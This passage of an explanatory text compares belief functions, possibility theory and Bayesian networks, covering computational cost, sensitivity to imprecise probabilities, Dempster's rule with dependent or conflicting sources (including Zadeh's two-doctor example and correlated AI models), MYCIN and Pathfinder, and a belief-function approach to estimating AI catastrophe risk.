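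This count is a worst case. The medical test in the earlier example needed only one set, "flu or cold", and one number, 0.8. A mass function of this kind, with one set of answers besides the whole frame, is a simple support function, and an expert can state it about as easily as a probability. But the number of focal sets can grow quickly when a program combines many of these functions. Suppose a second test puts 0.5 on "cold or allergy". Dempster's rule then gives 0.4 to cold, 0.4 to "flu or cold", 0.1 to "cold or allergy" and 0.1 to the whole frame, so two focal sets have become four. *A Monte-Carlo Algorithm for Dempster-Shafer Belief* (Wilson, 2013), a paper from the early 1990s, gives an upper limit of 2^q focal sets, where q is the number of sources or answers, whichever is smaller. For fifty judgements about fifty answers, a computer could have to store about 10^15 masses.

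### Breaking a large problem into small ones

Suppose that three of the ten yes-or-no events are diseases, which a patient may have in any combination, and the other seven are symptoms. Without further assumptions, the joint distribution has 1,023 free numbers. A Bayesian network might assume that the diseases occur independently, that each symptom has two of them as direct causes, and that the symptoms are independent of one another once we know which diseases the patient has. The joint distribution is then a product:

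p(all ten variables) = the product of p(variable | its direct causes) over the ten variables.

Each disease needs one prior. Each symptom needs four probabilities, one for each combination of its two causes. The total is 3 + 7 × 4 = 31.

A symptom with ten possible causes would still need 1,024 probabilities. Builders often avoid this with a "noisy-OR" link, which assumes that each cause present has its own independent chance of producing the symptom. A further number, the leak, covers causes outside the model. If a cold produces sneezing with probability 0.8 and an allergy with 0.6, and the leak is 0.1, a patient with both sneezes with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.928. With this link, ten causes need only 11 numbers. In a paper from the 1980s, *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, Henrion (2013) used generalisations of the link to build a network of 30 variables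 from expert opinion, and noted that hardly anyone had published a much larger one.

These savings depend on the assumptions. Fever causes sweating, so the two remain related even among patients known to have flu, and the network needs an extra arrow from fever to sweating. But rough assumptions can still give good diagnoses. Researchers rebuilt Quick Medical Reference, a large diagnostic program, as a Bayesian network with independent diseases and noisy-OR links. It diagnosed about as well as the original, according to *Why Is Diagnosis Using Belief Networks Insensitive to Imprecision In Probabilities?* (Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues, 2013).

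Working out the arrows in a Bayesian network also takes time. *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters* (Oniśko and Druzdzel, 2024) describes Hepar II, a 70-variable network for liver disorders. Working out its structure took about 50 hours of interviews with three physicians. The probabilities came from patient records.

The same structure also reduces the computation. The burglar-alarm calculation, for example, started with the probability of the alarm and did not require listing all 32 combinations of the five variables. *An Axiomatic Framework for Bayesian and Belief-function Propagation* (Shenoy and Shafer, 2013), written in the late 1980s, showed that this kind of local computation also works for belief functions.

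Their method starts with pieces of knowledge, each about a small group of variables. The groups must form a tree in which a variable shared by two groups also belongs to every group on the path between them. Starting at the outer ends of the tree, the program removes from each piece the variables that the next group does not share, then combines what is left with the next group's piece. It repeats this until it reaches the last group, where it gets the correct result for that group's variables. The method works if the result does not depend on the order of combination, or on whether a variable found in only one piece is removed before or after combining. Probabilities meet these conditions when pieces are combined by multiplication and variables are removed by addition, as do belief functions when pieces are combined by Dempster's rule and variables are removed from the focal sets.

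If the groups do not form a tree, the program has to merge some of them, and the amount of computation depends mainly on the size of the largest group. Group size matters far more for belief functions than for probabilities. If ten yes-or-no events form a chain, each of the nine neighbouring pairs has four combinations. That makes 36 table entries for probabilities and 9 × 16 = 144 sets of combinations for belief functions, compared with 2^1,024 sets for all ten events together. But a single group of five events has 32 combinations and more than four billion sets of combinations. A probability table reaches that size only when the group has 32 events.

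Shenoy, Shafer and Mellouli (2013), in *Propagation of Belief Functions*, argue that people need this division into small pieces as much as machines do, because nobody can judge a large problem all at once. *Dempsterian-Shaferian Belief Network From Data* (2018) maintains, however, that a joint belief function cannot be broken down into conditional belief functions as the literature defines them. Shenoy and Shafer considered this unimportant because their calculation needs only factors of some kind. It does matter to a physician, who can answer "how likely is a fever if the patient has flu?" from experience but may not know how to supply a factor with no such meaning.

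### What the hardness results rule out

Even with a compact network, the calculation can take too long. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that a network can encode any logical formula. One way is to use a fair coin for each variable in the formula and add nodes that calculate, without any randomness, whether the formula is true. The probability of "true" is above zero exactly when some assignment of values satisfies the formula, and deciding whether one exists is a standard NP-hard problem.

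Approximating the answer is also hard in general. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that getting within a fixed error of the right probability is NP-hard, and Dan Roth showed that getting within a fixed ratio of it is as hard as counting all the solutions of such a formula. Complexity theorists call counting problems of this difficulty #P-complete and believe they are much harder than finding a single solution. Computing with Dempster's rule is also #P-complete, and *A Belief Model for Conflicting and Uncertain Evidence* (2023) cites a proof that this holds even when every source supplies only a simple support function. So neither theory has a practical advantage in the worst case.

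On the usual assumption that P ≠ NP, these theorems rule out a method that is fast for every network, but not methods that are fast for many networks. Networks with low treewidth, a measure of how large the groups in the tree have to become, are one favourable case. *Exact and approximate inference in graphical models* (2015) advises estimating the treewidth before giving up on an exact answer. *Learning Bounded Treewidth Bayesian Networks with Thousands of Variables* (2016) presents a method for learning a network from data while keeping its treewidth low.

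Dagum and Luby found a fast randomised approximation for another kind of network, in which no value of a variable is vastly more probable under some causes than under others. The method allows a symptom whose probability varies between 0.01 and 0.05, but not a rule that makes its conclusion certain. The result therefore does not cover programs with exceptionless rules, such as the digit-addition program in DeepProbLog. *Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (2023) also notes that the running time grows exponentially with the number of digits of precision required.

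For belief functions, Wilson avoids listing the masses at all. In each trial, the program picks one focal set from each source at random, with probability equal to its mass, and intersects them. If nothing is left, it starts the trial again. The share of completed trials in which the intersection lies inside a claim approaches the belief in that claim. With the two medical tests above, about 40% of trials would end with "cold" alone. A thousand trials put the estimate within about 0.05 of the correct value, however many sources and answers there are. Wilson compared three methods on a workstation of the time, with as many sources as answers and half of all draws ending in conflict:

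| Sources and answers | Sampling | Exact, without listing masses | Listing every mass, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7 seconds | 9 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 25 | 13 seconds | 46 seconds | 1 hour |
| 35 | 17 seconds | 8 minutes | 1 month |
| 50 | 25 seconds | 2 hours (a rough upper limit) | 3,000 years |

The last column assumes about 10,000 multiplications per second. At a billion per second, the 3,000 years would shrink to about two weeks, but 100 sources and answers would still take 40 trillion years. Making a sampled estimate ten times as accurate takes a hundred times as many trials, and sampling slows down when the sources conflict strongly. Wilson was not worried by this slowdown, because extreme conflict usually means that Dempster's rule does not suit the evidence. Still, adding a source can only increase the share of failed draws, so a large collection of disagreeing sources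 may be slow to combine even if each one is reasonable.

### How precise do the numbers have to be?

Experts are often reluctant to state a probability because they feel they cannot be exact. In 1996 Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues, in *The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities*, tested whether inexact probabilities matter. They started with a 365-node medical network whose probabilities came from experts' ratings on a five-point scale. From it they extracted three smaller networks for diseases of the liver and bile ducts, with 42, 146 and 245 nodes, and they used the full network to generate artificial patients. Each patient appeared in five versions, from the first complaints alone to a full set of findings including biopsies. Henrion and colleagues give the details in a companion paper.

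The team then distorted the probabilities by converting each one to the base-10 logarithm of its odds, adding a random error with a standard deviation σ of 1, 2 or 3, and converting it back. Even σ = 1 is large, since an error of one standard deviation turns a probability of 0.8 into about 0.98 or 0.29. The team distorted priors, links and leaks separately, and made ten noisy versions of each network for each type of probability and each σ. With the three originals, this gave 273 networks and 291,200 runs.

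The score was the average probability that a network gave to each disease's true state, present or absent. With all the evidence and no noise, it averaged 0.978. Noise always lowered it, but Henrion and colleagues found the drop surprisingly small. Noise in the links lowered it most, mainly by making the networks less confident about diseases that were present. The team concluded that identifying the right diseases, findings and links matters much more than getting exact numbers.

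The score partly explains this result. Suppose that 70% of patients with certain findings have a disease. One program always gives the disease a probability of 0.7, while another gives 1 half the time and 0.4 the other half, at random. Both assign the correct answer an average probability of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, although the paper prints 0.56 because of an arithmetic error. A squared-error penalty would distinguish them, at 0.21 for the first program and 0.30 for the second. The original score even rewards exaggeration, since a program that always gave 1 would get 0.7. Henrion and colleagues acknowledge that their score is not a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster does best by reporting what it believes. They also warn that networks for prediction may be more sensitive, and that networks built largely from links other than noisy-OR may react differently to errors.

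Oniśko and Druzdzel repeated the test on Hepar II, and the average probability of the true diagnosis rose with the noise. They suspect that the noise made rare diseases look more common. For individual patients, the noise changed which disease ranked first, so they counted correct diagnoses in real patient records, using Hepar II and seven smaller networks learned from public medical data. Accuracy fell as noise increased in all eight networks, but errors with σ below about 0.2 made little difference. Noise at that level typically changes a probability of 0.8 to between 0.72 and 0.86. Excessive caution did the most harm, followed by random errors and then exaggerated confidence.

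An expert's probabilities can therefore be off by several percentage points without doing much harm, but probably not by a factor of ten in the odds. This weakens one argument for belief functions and credal sets, which is that they don't require experts to give overly exact numbers. Rough probabilities are often good enough for diagnosis, at least when there is plenty of evidence and the arrows in the network are correct.

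### A thousand classes and a hundred thousand tokens

Training supplies the numbers for an image classifier, so no expert has to. The size of the output still matters, because N possible answers allow up to 2^N focal sets, according to *Approximations for Decision Making in the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (2013). A common kind of image classification task has 1,000 classes, and a language model chooses each token, a word or part of a word, from a vocabulary that may contain 100,000.

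| Problem | Possible answers | Probabilities | Sets of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten exclusive answers | 10 | 10 | 1,024 |
| Ten overlapping events | 1,024 | 1,024 | about 10^308 |
| Image with 1,000 classes | 1,000 | 1,000 | about 10^301 |
| Next token | 100,000 | 100,000 | about 10^30,103 |

Possibility theory needs only one grade per answer, so it scales as well as probability does. A credal set with a separate bound for every event scales as badly as a belief function, because the number of events doubles with each added answer. Bayes' rule again becomes hard to compute if it has to cover the millions of weights inside a network, but the output is still one number per class.

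Local computation does little to speed up belief functions here, because it works by dividing many variables into small groups, and an image label is a single variable with 1,000 values. Other ways to reduce the computation depend on which sets carry mass. Wilson mentions a 1981 method that takes linear time when each piece of evidence points to a single answer or rules one out, and efficient methods for sets that form a hierarchy, such as dogs within mammals. A designer can also limit a network to a chosen list of focal sets, but then has to decide in advance which kinds of doubt it can represent.

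Text adds a further difficulty, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 sequences of just 20 tokens. A language model avoids listing them by calculating a probability for each possible next token, adding one token and repeating. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This is the product rule of a Bayesian network, except that each token may depend on all the earlier ones and a trained neural network replaces the probability tables. If joint belief functions do not break down into conditional ones, as *Dempsterian-Shaferian Belief Network From Data* maintains, a model that used belief functions could not simply adopt this method.

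### Two extra questions about AI risk

With only two possible answers, the count is no obstacle at all. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, proposes belief functions for judging whether AI will cause a catastrophe. There is little data on the question, and experts disagree widely. In one study, a group of sceptics put the probability at 0.001 and a group of concerned experts put it at 0.25. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability and add two questions:

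- How certain are you that this will happen, or how strong is the evidence for it?
- How certain are you that it will not happen, or how strong is the evidence against it?

The answers give a triplet [C, N, I], where C is the certainty that there will be a catastrophe, N is the certainty that there will be none, and I, for ignorance, is the remainder. Belief in a catastrophe is C, and its plausibility is C + I. Lohn illustrates this with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. The triplet for rolling a star is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], so the belief is 1/6 and the plausibility is 4/6.

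The second question provides information that a single number leaves out. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If they assign the rest of their belief to ignorance, Dempster's rule gives a combined belief of 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32. If they assign it to there being no catastrophe, the combined belief is only 0.042. The answers could also show where the two groups in the study disagree. Lohn points out that both groups' probabilities are compatible with the same 0.0005 belief in a catastrophe if the sceptics see much stronger evidence against it. This is only a mathematical possibility, and Lohn thinks the groups' stated reasons suggest different beliefs.

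It is less clear what the number for ignorance means. Someone looking at the die can count the unseen sides. Lohn suggests asking experts what fraction of the necessary information they have, but nobody knows how much information a forecast about advanced AI would require. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, use a separate category for cases in which people do not know the relevant outcomes or mechanisms, and argue that neither probabilities nor ranges are meaningful there. Some AI risks may belong in that category.

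The brief's conversion to probability is also questionable. Lohn uses p = C / (C + N), which turns [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] into 0.25. This doesn't match the brief's description of ignorance as acting like a uniform prior, since dividing the 0.996 equally between the two outcomes gives 0.499. The formula would also give a probability of 1 for an expert with almost no evidence, whose triplet is [0.001, 0, 0.999].

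A different problem with plausibility is that any imagined disaster nobody has studied has a plausibility close to 1, because there is no evidence against it. Lohn expects that high plausibilities may motivate stronger policy, but they cannot show which of many unstudied risks deserves attention first. Lohn also concedes that experts have more practice with probabilities, and that there are no past AI catastrophes to check either kind of answer against. Kutej and Rass found that probabilistic methods still predominate in risk management generally, although they consider evidence theory well suited to cases where knowledge is missing. The two questions are worth asking even without the arithmetic, because an expert who sees strong evidence against a catastrophe and one who sees no evidence either way would give a policymaker very different advice.

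## Combining evidence from sources that are not independent

Lohn's combined figure for two experts came from Dempster's rule, which assumes its sources are independent. Two experts who have read the same papers are not independent, and neither are two neural networks trained on the same data. The rule counts their shared evidence twice, so the result can look far more certain than the evidence justifies.

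### What Dempster's rule assumes

Dempster's rule multiplies masses and intersects focal sets, as in the earlier examples. Products from sets with no answer in common make up the conflict, K, which the rule discards before it rescales the rest. For two mass functions m1 and m2 on the same frame:

- K = the sum of m1(B) × m2(C) over all B and C that do not overlap;
- m(A) = (the sum of m1(B) × m2(C) over all B and C whose intersection is A) / (1 − K).

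The patient's first test put 0.8 on "flu or cold" and 0.2 on the whole frame. Suppose another test puts 0.5 on allergy and 0.5 on the whole frame. The conflict is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. That leaves 0.4 for "flu or cold", 0.1 for allergy and 0.1 for the whole frame. Dividing each by their sum, 0.6, gives about 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17.

This multiplication makes sense only if the two bodies of evidence are distinct. *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions Induced by Non Distinct Bodies* (Denœux, 2007) explains this to mean that no elementary item of evidence may be counted twice. Random samples with no members in common are distinct. Dempster's example of evidence that is not distinct was "opinions of different people based on overlapping experiences".

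In Bayes' rule, the probability of two pieces of evidence under a hypothesis is

p(E1 and E2 | H) = p(E1 | H) × p(E2 | E1, H).

The last factor accounts for dependence. If a second doctor only repeats what the first one said, this factor equals 1 under every hypothesis, and the second opinion changes nothing. Many programs replace the factor with p(E2 | H), which assumes independence and can be as wrong as Dempster's rule. But the full formula does have a place for a correction. Denœux notes that Dempster's rule can also handle dependence if someone can describe it mathematically, but that often nobody can.

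"Independent" can also mean different things. In the commentaries that Clark and colleagues collected, Lemmer warns against using Dempster's rule to draw conclusions about a population from accurate sensors, even if the sensors operate independently. Suppose 90% of aircraft are friendly, and a radar and an infrared sensor both identify every aircraft correctly. Each reports "friendly" 90% of the time. Combining these shares as masses gives 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99, although the true share is 0.9. The sensors agree because they observe the same aircraft. Combining their reports with Bayes' rule avoids the mistake because it requires only that their errors be independent for a given aircraft.

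### Zadeh's two doctors

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule concerns sources that contradict each other. In Lotfi Zadeh's example from 1979, two equally reliable doctors examine a patient who has meningitis, a concussion or a brain tumour. Both assign a belief of 0.01 to a tumour, but one assigns 0.99 to meningitis and the other assigns 0.99 to concussion.

| | Concussion (0.99) | Tumour (0.01) |
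|---|---|---|
| Meningitis (0.99) | 0.9801, conflict | 0.0099, conflict |
| Tumour (0.01) | 0.0099, conflict | 0.0001, tumour |

The rule discards the conflict of 0.9999 and divides the remaining 0.0001 by 0.0001, so the belief in a tumour is 1, although both doctors consider a tumour very unlikely. In *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, Dezert, Tchamova and Han use 0.9 and 0.1 instead and also get a belief of 1.

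*On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Zadeh and Ralescu, 2013), a paper from the 1980s, questions the rescaling step. But *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule* (2013) shows that Dempster's rule is the only one that satisfies two fairly simple assumptions. Defenders of the rule have therefore mostly blamed the inputs. According to R Project's *Zadeh Example*, a tutorial for a statistics package, Rolf Haenni argued in 2005 that the surprising result comes from how Zadeh models the situation. The doctor who suspects meningitis rules out concussion by giving it exactly 0, and the other doctor rules out meningitis in the same way, so only a tumour is left.

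Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion. If the doctors' figures are likelihoods, meningitis gets 0.99 × 0, concussion gets 0 × 0.99, and only the tumour's product is above zero. Any prior that gives a tumour some chance therefore leads to a posterior of 1 for the tumour. Dezert and colleagues object that the two rules disagree once the prior is informative, which is true in general but doesn't affect this case. Haenni's explanation identifies the cause of the result, though *DSmT*, which presents a rival theory of combination, claims that it merely restates the problem. A small change to the figures supports Haenni's explanation. If each doctor gives 0.001 rather than 0 to the other's diagnosis and 0.989 to their own, Dempster's rule gives meningitis and concussion about 0.48 each and a tumour about 0.05.

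Few doctors mean exactly 0, and few are perfectly reliable. Discounting allows for this with a number α that expresses doubt about a source. It multiplies all of the source's masses by 1 − α and adds α to the whole frame. With α = 0.1 for both doctors, meningitis and concussion get about 0.47 each, a tumour gets 0.01, and the whole frame keeps 0.05. Even α = 0.01 reduces the tumour to 0.015. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* objects that discounting is an improvised repair after a bad result, and asks what to do when nobody knows how reliable the sources are. The first objection is fair if α is introduced only after the conflict appears. The second is less serious in this example, since almost any α above zero removes the false certainty.

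Philippe Smets proposed leaving out the rescaling. The 0.9999 then stays on the empty set, where it can also indicate that the true answer is missing from the frame. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) points out that this only postpones the problem, because calculating pignistic probabilities requires the same division and again gives the tumour a probability of 1. The delay is still useful if the program checks the conflict before the division and orders another test.

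A more thorough change is to assume that at least one doctor is right, without knowing which. The disjunctive rule, which *Reasoning with random sets* (2024) describes alongside Dempster's, gives each product to the union of the two sets instead of their intersection, so "meningitis or concussion" gets 0.9801. The R Project tutorial reaches this result with a small network, in which meningitis and concussion each have a plausibility of 0.99 and a tumour has 0.02. This summarises the disagreement sensibly, but the rule is weak when sources agree. The belief in a claim is the product of the separate beliefs, so two sources that each support it to degree 0.7 give only 0.49.

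Dezert and colleagues tried to settle the dispute with an electronic circuit that has one lamp per disease. One half of the circuit sends current to the meningitis and tumour lamps in a ratio of nine to one, and the other half does the same for concussion and tumour. With both halves on, about 45% of the simulated current goes to meningitis, 45% to concussion and 10% to tumour, which they take as physical evidence against Dempster's rule. But the circuit is designed to add the two currents, so it calculates an average. It can also light all three lamps at once, although the patient has only one disease.

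### A possibilistic way out?

*Resolving Zadeh's Paradox* (Bychkova, Bychkov and Lytvynchuk, December 2025) argues that possibility theory avoids the problem altogether. Its rule takes the smaller of the two possibilities and the larger of the two necessities for each answer. The paper reports a combined possibility of 1 for meningitis, 1 for concussion and 0.01 for a tumour, with every necessity at 0.

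The rule does not produce these numbers. The doctor who suspects concussion gives meningitis a possibility of 0, so the smaller value for meningitis is 0. The same goes for concussion, and a tumour keeps 0.01:

| | Doctor who suspects meningitis | Doctor who suspects concussion | Smaller value | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Concussion | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tumour | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

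At least one answer must have possibility 1, so the smaller values need rescaling. This gives the tumour 1 and the other diagnoses 0, which is Zadeh's result again. For the necessities, the larger value is 0.99 for both meningitis and concussion, so the rule makes two mutually exclusive diagnoses nearly certain. Taking the maximum would give the reported possibilities, and it assumes, like the disjunctive rule, only that at least one doctor is right.

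In their medical case study, Bychkova and colleagues list the two doctors' assessments side by side without combining them, and conclude that the patient needs more tests. They also recommend that a program report the conflict as a warning. Both are good advice, but a program that uses Dempster's rule can give the same warning, since it already calculates K.

### The assumption inside MYCIN's rules

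Builders of expert systems liked rules partly because they could add or delete one without changing the others. *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, a 1986 paper (Heckerman and Horvitz, 2013), distinguishes two meanings of this modularity. One is that the program still runs after someone adds a rule, and the other is that the existing rules remain correct. Both hold in pure logic, where a rule that parallel lines never meet stays true whatever other rules are added. With uncertain rules, the program still runs, but the numbers attached to the existing rules may no longer be right.

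MYCIN gave each rule one certainty factor, regardless of what the program had already found out. This relies on the independence that MYCIN's team had silently assumed, and Heckerman and Horvitz explain why findings are rarely independent when the hypothesis is false. Suppose someone holds one of three equally likely urns:

- urn 1 is half white and half black;
- urn 2 is all white;
- urn 3 is all black.

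The person draws a ball, puts it back and draws again. If the first ball is black, the probability of urn 1 does not change, because black has probability 1/2 with urn 1 and also 1/2 on average with the other two. If the first ball is white, it rules out urn 3, and a black ball on the second draw then proves that the urn is number 1. The rule "black suggests urn 1" needs a factor of 0 when black comes first and 1 when black follows white. The draws are independent given any one urn, but "not urn 1" is a mixture of two urns, and the first draw changes their relative probabilities. The same problem can arise in any diagnosis with more than two candidates.

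A finding with two possible causes creates a similar problem. In the burglar-alarm example, the alarm alone raises the probability of a burglary from 0.1 to about 0.36. If the owner already knows of an earthquake strong enough to set off the alarm, the probability stays at 0.1, so no single factor for "alarm suggests burglary" fits both situations.

A belief network handles this with one table for the alarm that covers every combination of causes. It also keeps a limited form of modularity. In Heckerman and Horvitz's version, the owner remembers that it is April Fools' Day, so the neighbour who phoned about the alarm may be joking. The builder adds a variable for the date and an arrow from it to the phone call, then revises only the phone call's table.

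MYCIN combined two supporting rules with the formula x + y − xy, which is also what Dempster's rule gives for two sources that support the same claim to degrees x and y. *Managing Uncertainty in Rule Based Cognitive Models* (2013) cites a proof that Heckerman's revised certainty factors are a special case of belief-function theory. A builder who replaced certainty factors with belief functions would still have had the problem of dependent evidence.

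### Three methods on the same patients

At the first workshops on uncertainty in AI, some researchers argued that the choice of method hardly affects a large system's performance. Heckerman tested this claim in 1988 on Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing lymph node diseases from tissue samples (*An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, 2013). The project had begun in 1983 with a rule-based version and then tried several ways of handling uncertainty (Heckerman, *Probabilistic Similarity Networks*, 2019). When the team switched from a method inspired by belief functions to Bayes' rule, they didn't tell the pathologist who had supplied the program's knowledge. He exclaimed, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!"

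The formal test compared three methods that all used the same probabilities from the pathologist, covering 51 diseases and more than 130 features:

- **Simple Bayes** multiplies the probabilities of the findings under each disease, assuming that the findings are independent given the disease.
- **Odds-likelihood**, a close relative of certainty factors, compares each disease with all the others together. It also assumes independence when the disease is absent.
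- **Naive Dempster-Shafer** gives each disease its own frame, with the answers "present" and "absent", and uses Dempster's rule to combine the support from each finding.

Heckerman drew 26 cases at random from a library of difficult referrals, with no diagnosis repeated. A junior pathologist recorded the features. The expert then assessed the disease probabilities and rated each method's output from 0 to 10, with the outputs in random order. Heckerman also estimated the harm from wrong diagnoses in micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of death). The averages give more weight to common diseases.

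| | Simple Bayes | Odds-likelihood | Naive Dempster-Shafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best diagnosis by the expert's standard | 17 of 24 | 17 of 24 | 12 of 24 |
| Expert's rating | 8.52 | 7.33 | 0.03 |
| Added risk in micromorts | 831 | 831 | 10,587 |

The belief-function method carries about 10,000 micromorts more risk than the others, or an extra 1% chance of death. This refutes the claim that the choice of method never matters, but it is weak evidence against belief functions in general. Heckerman, who helped invent this method, presents it as a warning of what novices can do with a confusing literature. The method uses the probability of a disease after a single finding as the mass for that disease, so it counts the prior again with every finding. Suppose a disease has a prior of 0.3 and ten findings have nothing to do with it. Each finding contributes 0.3, and together they give a belief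 of 1 − 0.7^10 = 0.97 before the program rescales across diseases. The method also ignores evidence against a disease, because a finding that rules the disease out contributes a mass of 0 and leaves the belief unchanged.

The Bayesian method had trouble with dependence too. The team had merged obviously related features, such as the extent and the distribution of dead tissue, but subtler dependencies remained. In five of the 24 cases the expert preferred the odds-likelihood output, and Heckerman suspects that simple Bayes was overconfident because it had counted related findings twice. The table also leaves out two of the 26 cases, in which the expert found the list of features confusing and both of the better methods gave every disease a probability of 0. This happened because each disease was ruled out by at least one finding that the pathologist had given a probability of 0 for that disease.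 Zeros cause a similar problem in Zadeh's example, although there they leave one possible diagnosis, a tumour.

### Ten copies of one model

Dependence is harder to avoid when the sources are AI models. Suppose a developer asks ten copies of one language model whether a claim is true, and treats each answer as a mass of 0.7 on "true" and 0.3 on the whole frame. Dempster's rule leaves 0.3^10, about 0.000006, on the whole frame, so the belief in the claim is 0.999994. But the copies have the same weights and learned from the same text. If the claim is a common error in that text, all ten will probably repeat it, and the last nine answers may add no evidence to the first. Bayes' rule does little better if the developer wrongly assumes the answers are independent. If each copy is right 70% of the time and the prior is even, ten agreeing answers give a probability of 0.9998.

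How much a second source adds depends on how often both fail together. Cattaneo's *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* (2003) treats Dempster's rule as one of a family of rules that distribute mass differently over pairs of focal sets. If two copies each support the same answer with mass 0.7, the remaining 0.3 can be read as the chance that a copy's answer carries no information. Dempster's rule treats these failures as independent, so the probability that both copies fail is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and the combined belief is 0.91. If the copies always fail together, that probability is 0.3 and the belief is 0.7, and if they never do, the belief is 1. The combined belief can therefore be anything from 0.7 to 1.

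Denœux's cautious rule is for cases where the overlap is unknown. It splits each mass function into simple ones that each support one set A and leave a weight w(A) on the whole frame. Dempster's rule multiplies the weights that two sources give to the same set, whereas the cautious rule keeps the smaller one. All ten copies leave a weight of 0.3, so the cautious rule keeps 0.3 and the belief stays at 0.7. Possibility theory gets the same result by taking minimums. Each copy gives "false" a possibility of 0.3, so the combined possibility is also 0.3 and the necessity of "true" is 0.7. Destercke and Dubois (2011) state the principle behind such rules as never presupposing more belief than the evidence justifies.

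The cautious rule can be used only if every source leaves some mass on the whole frame, and Zadeh's doctors leave none. Some mass functions can be decomposed only if certain weights exceed 1. Denœux gives an example of such a case in which the "cautious" result is more committed than the one from the unnormalised version of Dempster's rule.

Caution also throws away evidence that really is separate. Suppose two doctors have read the same patient record, which supports flu to degree 0.5. One has also run a test that supports flu to degree 0.4, and the other a different test that supports it to degree 0.6. Combining the record with their own tests, they arrive at beliefs of 0.7 and 0.8. Three ways of combining them give different answers:

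| Method | Weight left on the whole frame | Belief in flu |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule, which counts the record twice | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Record and both tests, each counted once | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Cautious rule | the smaller of 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.80 |

The cautious rule avoids counting the record twice, but it also ignores the weaker test. If ten laboratories each ran their own test and found support of 0.7, the rule would return 0.7, the same as for one laboratory.

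Denœux measured this trade-off in a simulation with two classes and ten features. Nine features shared a pairwise correlation of 0, 0.5 or 0.9, and the tenth was independent of them. For each correlation, the program classified 5,000 examples from each class. The unnormalised version of Dempster's rule performed best when the features were independent, and the cautious rule performed best when they were correlated. A rule between the two came second every time. Denœux suggests learning the best compromise from examples, which requires knowing the right answers for them.

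Engineers who combine detectors face the same choice. *Inter-Domain Fusion for Enhanced Intrusion Detection in Power Systems* (2021) includes the cautious rule among its methods for detecting attacks on electricity grids, because real sources of evidence may not be independent. The rule is a reasonable precaution, but it does not measure how far the detectors' errors overlap.

Where the right answers are available, developers can measure how much the models' errors overlap. Suppose two models each get 30% of a set of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 9% of the questions and both right on 49%, so they are right 84% of the time when they agree. If both are wrong on 25%, both are right on 65%, so they are right only 72% of the time when they agree. Agreement from the second model then raises confidence in an answer from 70% to 72%, whereas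 agreement from an independent model would raise it to 84%.

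## From degrees of belief to decisions

A second opinion that raises confidence in a diagnosis from 70% to 84% helps the patient only if it changes what the doctor does. In 1988 Paul Cohen, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts, complained that researchers on uncertainty had largely ignored how beliefs affect decisions. He said they studied "a single aspect of a single task", revising degrees of belief in problems such as diagnosis, while AI was turning to planning, design, robotics and process control. He concluded that most of their work was irrelevant to the problems AI researchers then faced.

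In the commentaries that Clark and colleagues collected, Cohen's evidence was a count of about 50 papers from a 1987 workshop on uncertainty in AI. Roughly half mentioned no application, though diagnostic expert systems had clearly influenced them. Of the others, two described vision systems, and all but four of the rest dealt with diagnosis or with acquiring knowledge for it. The count shows that the field was narrow, but it is weaker evidence that the work was irrelevant, because a general method for revising beliefs can be useful in tasks its inventors never mention.

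### Programs that choose what to do next

Cohen thought the best AI programs handled uncertainty through control, meaning the choice of what to do next. One example was Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program with separate modules for sounds, words and grammar. The sounds alone might not distinguish "tell Bob rings" from "till Bob brings", but the modules could resolve the ambiguity by sharing their guesses. Saffiotti's survey *An AI view of the treatment of uncertainty*, which provoked Cohen's commentary, lists Hearsay-II among the programs that cope with uncertainty without representing it. But the survey also describes the program as giving more computing time to modules whose information was more certain and more useful, so Hearsay-II relied on some measure of certainty even though it had no formal theory of uncertainty.

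Cohen's other main example was his team's program MUM (Managing Uncertainty in Medicine), which planned questions, tests and treatments for chest and abdominal pain. *Steps Towards Programs that Manage Uncertainty* (Cohen, 1986) describes a physician's plan for suspected angina that the team wanted MUM to reproduce. The physician first asks about age, sex and the pain, because these questions cost nothing and may rule angina out. An electrocardiogram is cheap, but it detects angina only during an attack. If it shows nothing, the physician starts treatment anyway. Relief from the treatment is evidence of angina, and a stress test at this stage would give stronger evidence than the decision requires. An angiogram would settle the diagnosis, but the physician delays it as long as possible because of its cost. MUM needed only seven levels of belief, from "confirmed" to "disconfirmed".

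Uncertainty can even make a choice easier. Suppose drugs A, B and C work against one possible infection, and B, D and E against another. A doctor who cannot tell the infections apart prescribes B, which works against both, and the exact degrees of belief don't matter. But they would matter if B had worse side effects than A, because the doctor would need to know how likely the second infection was.

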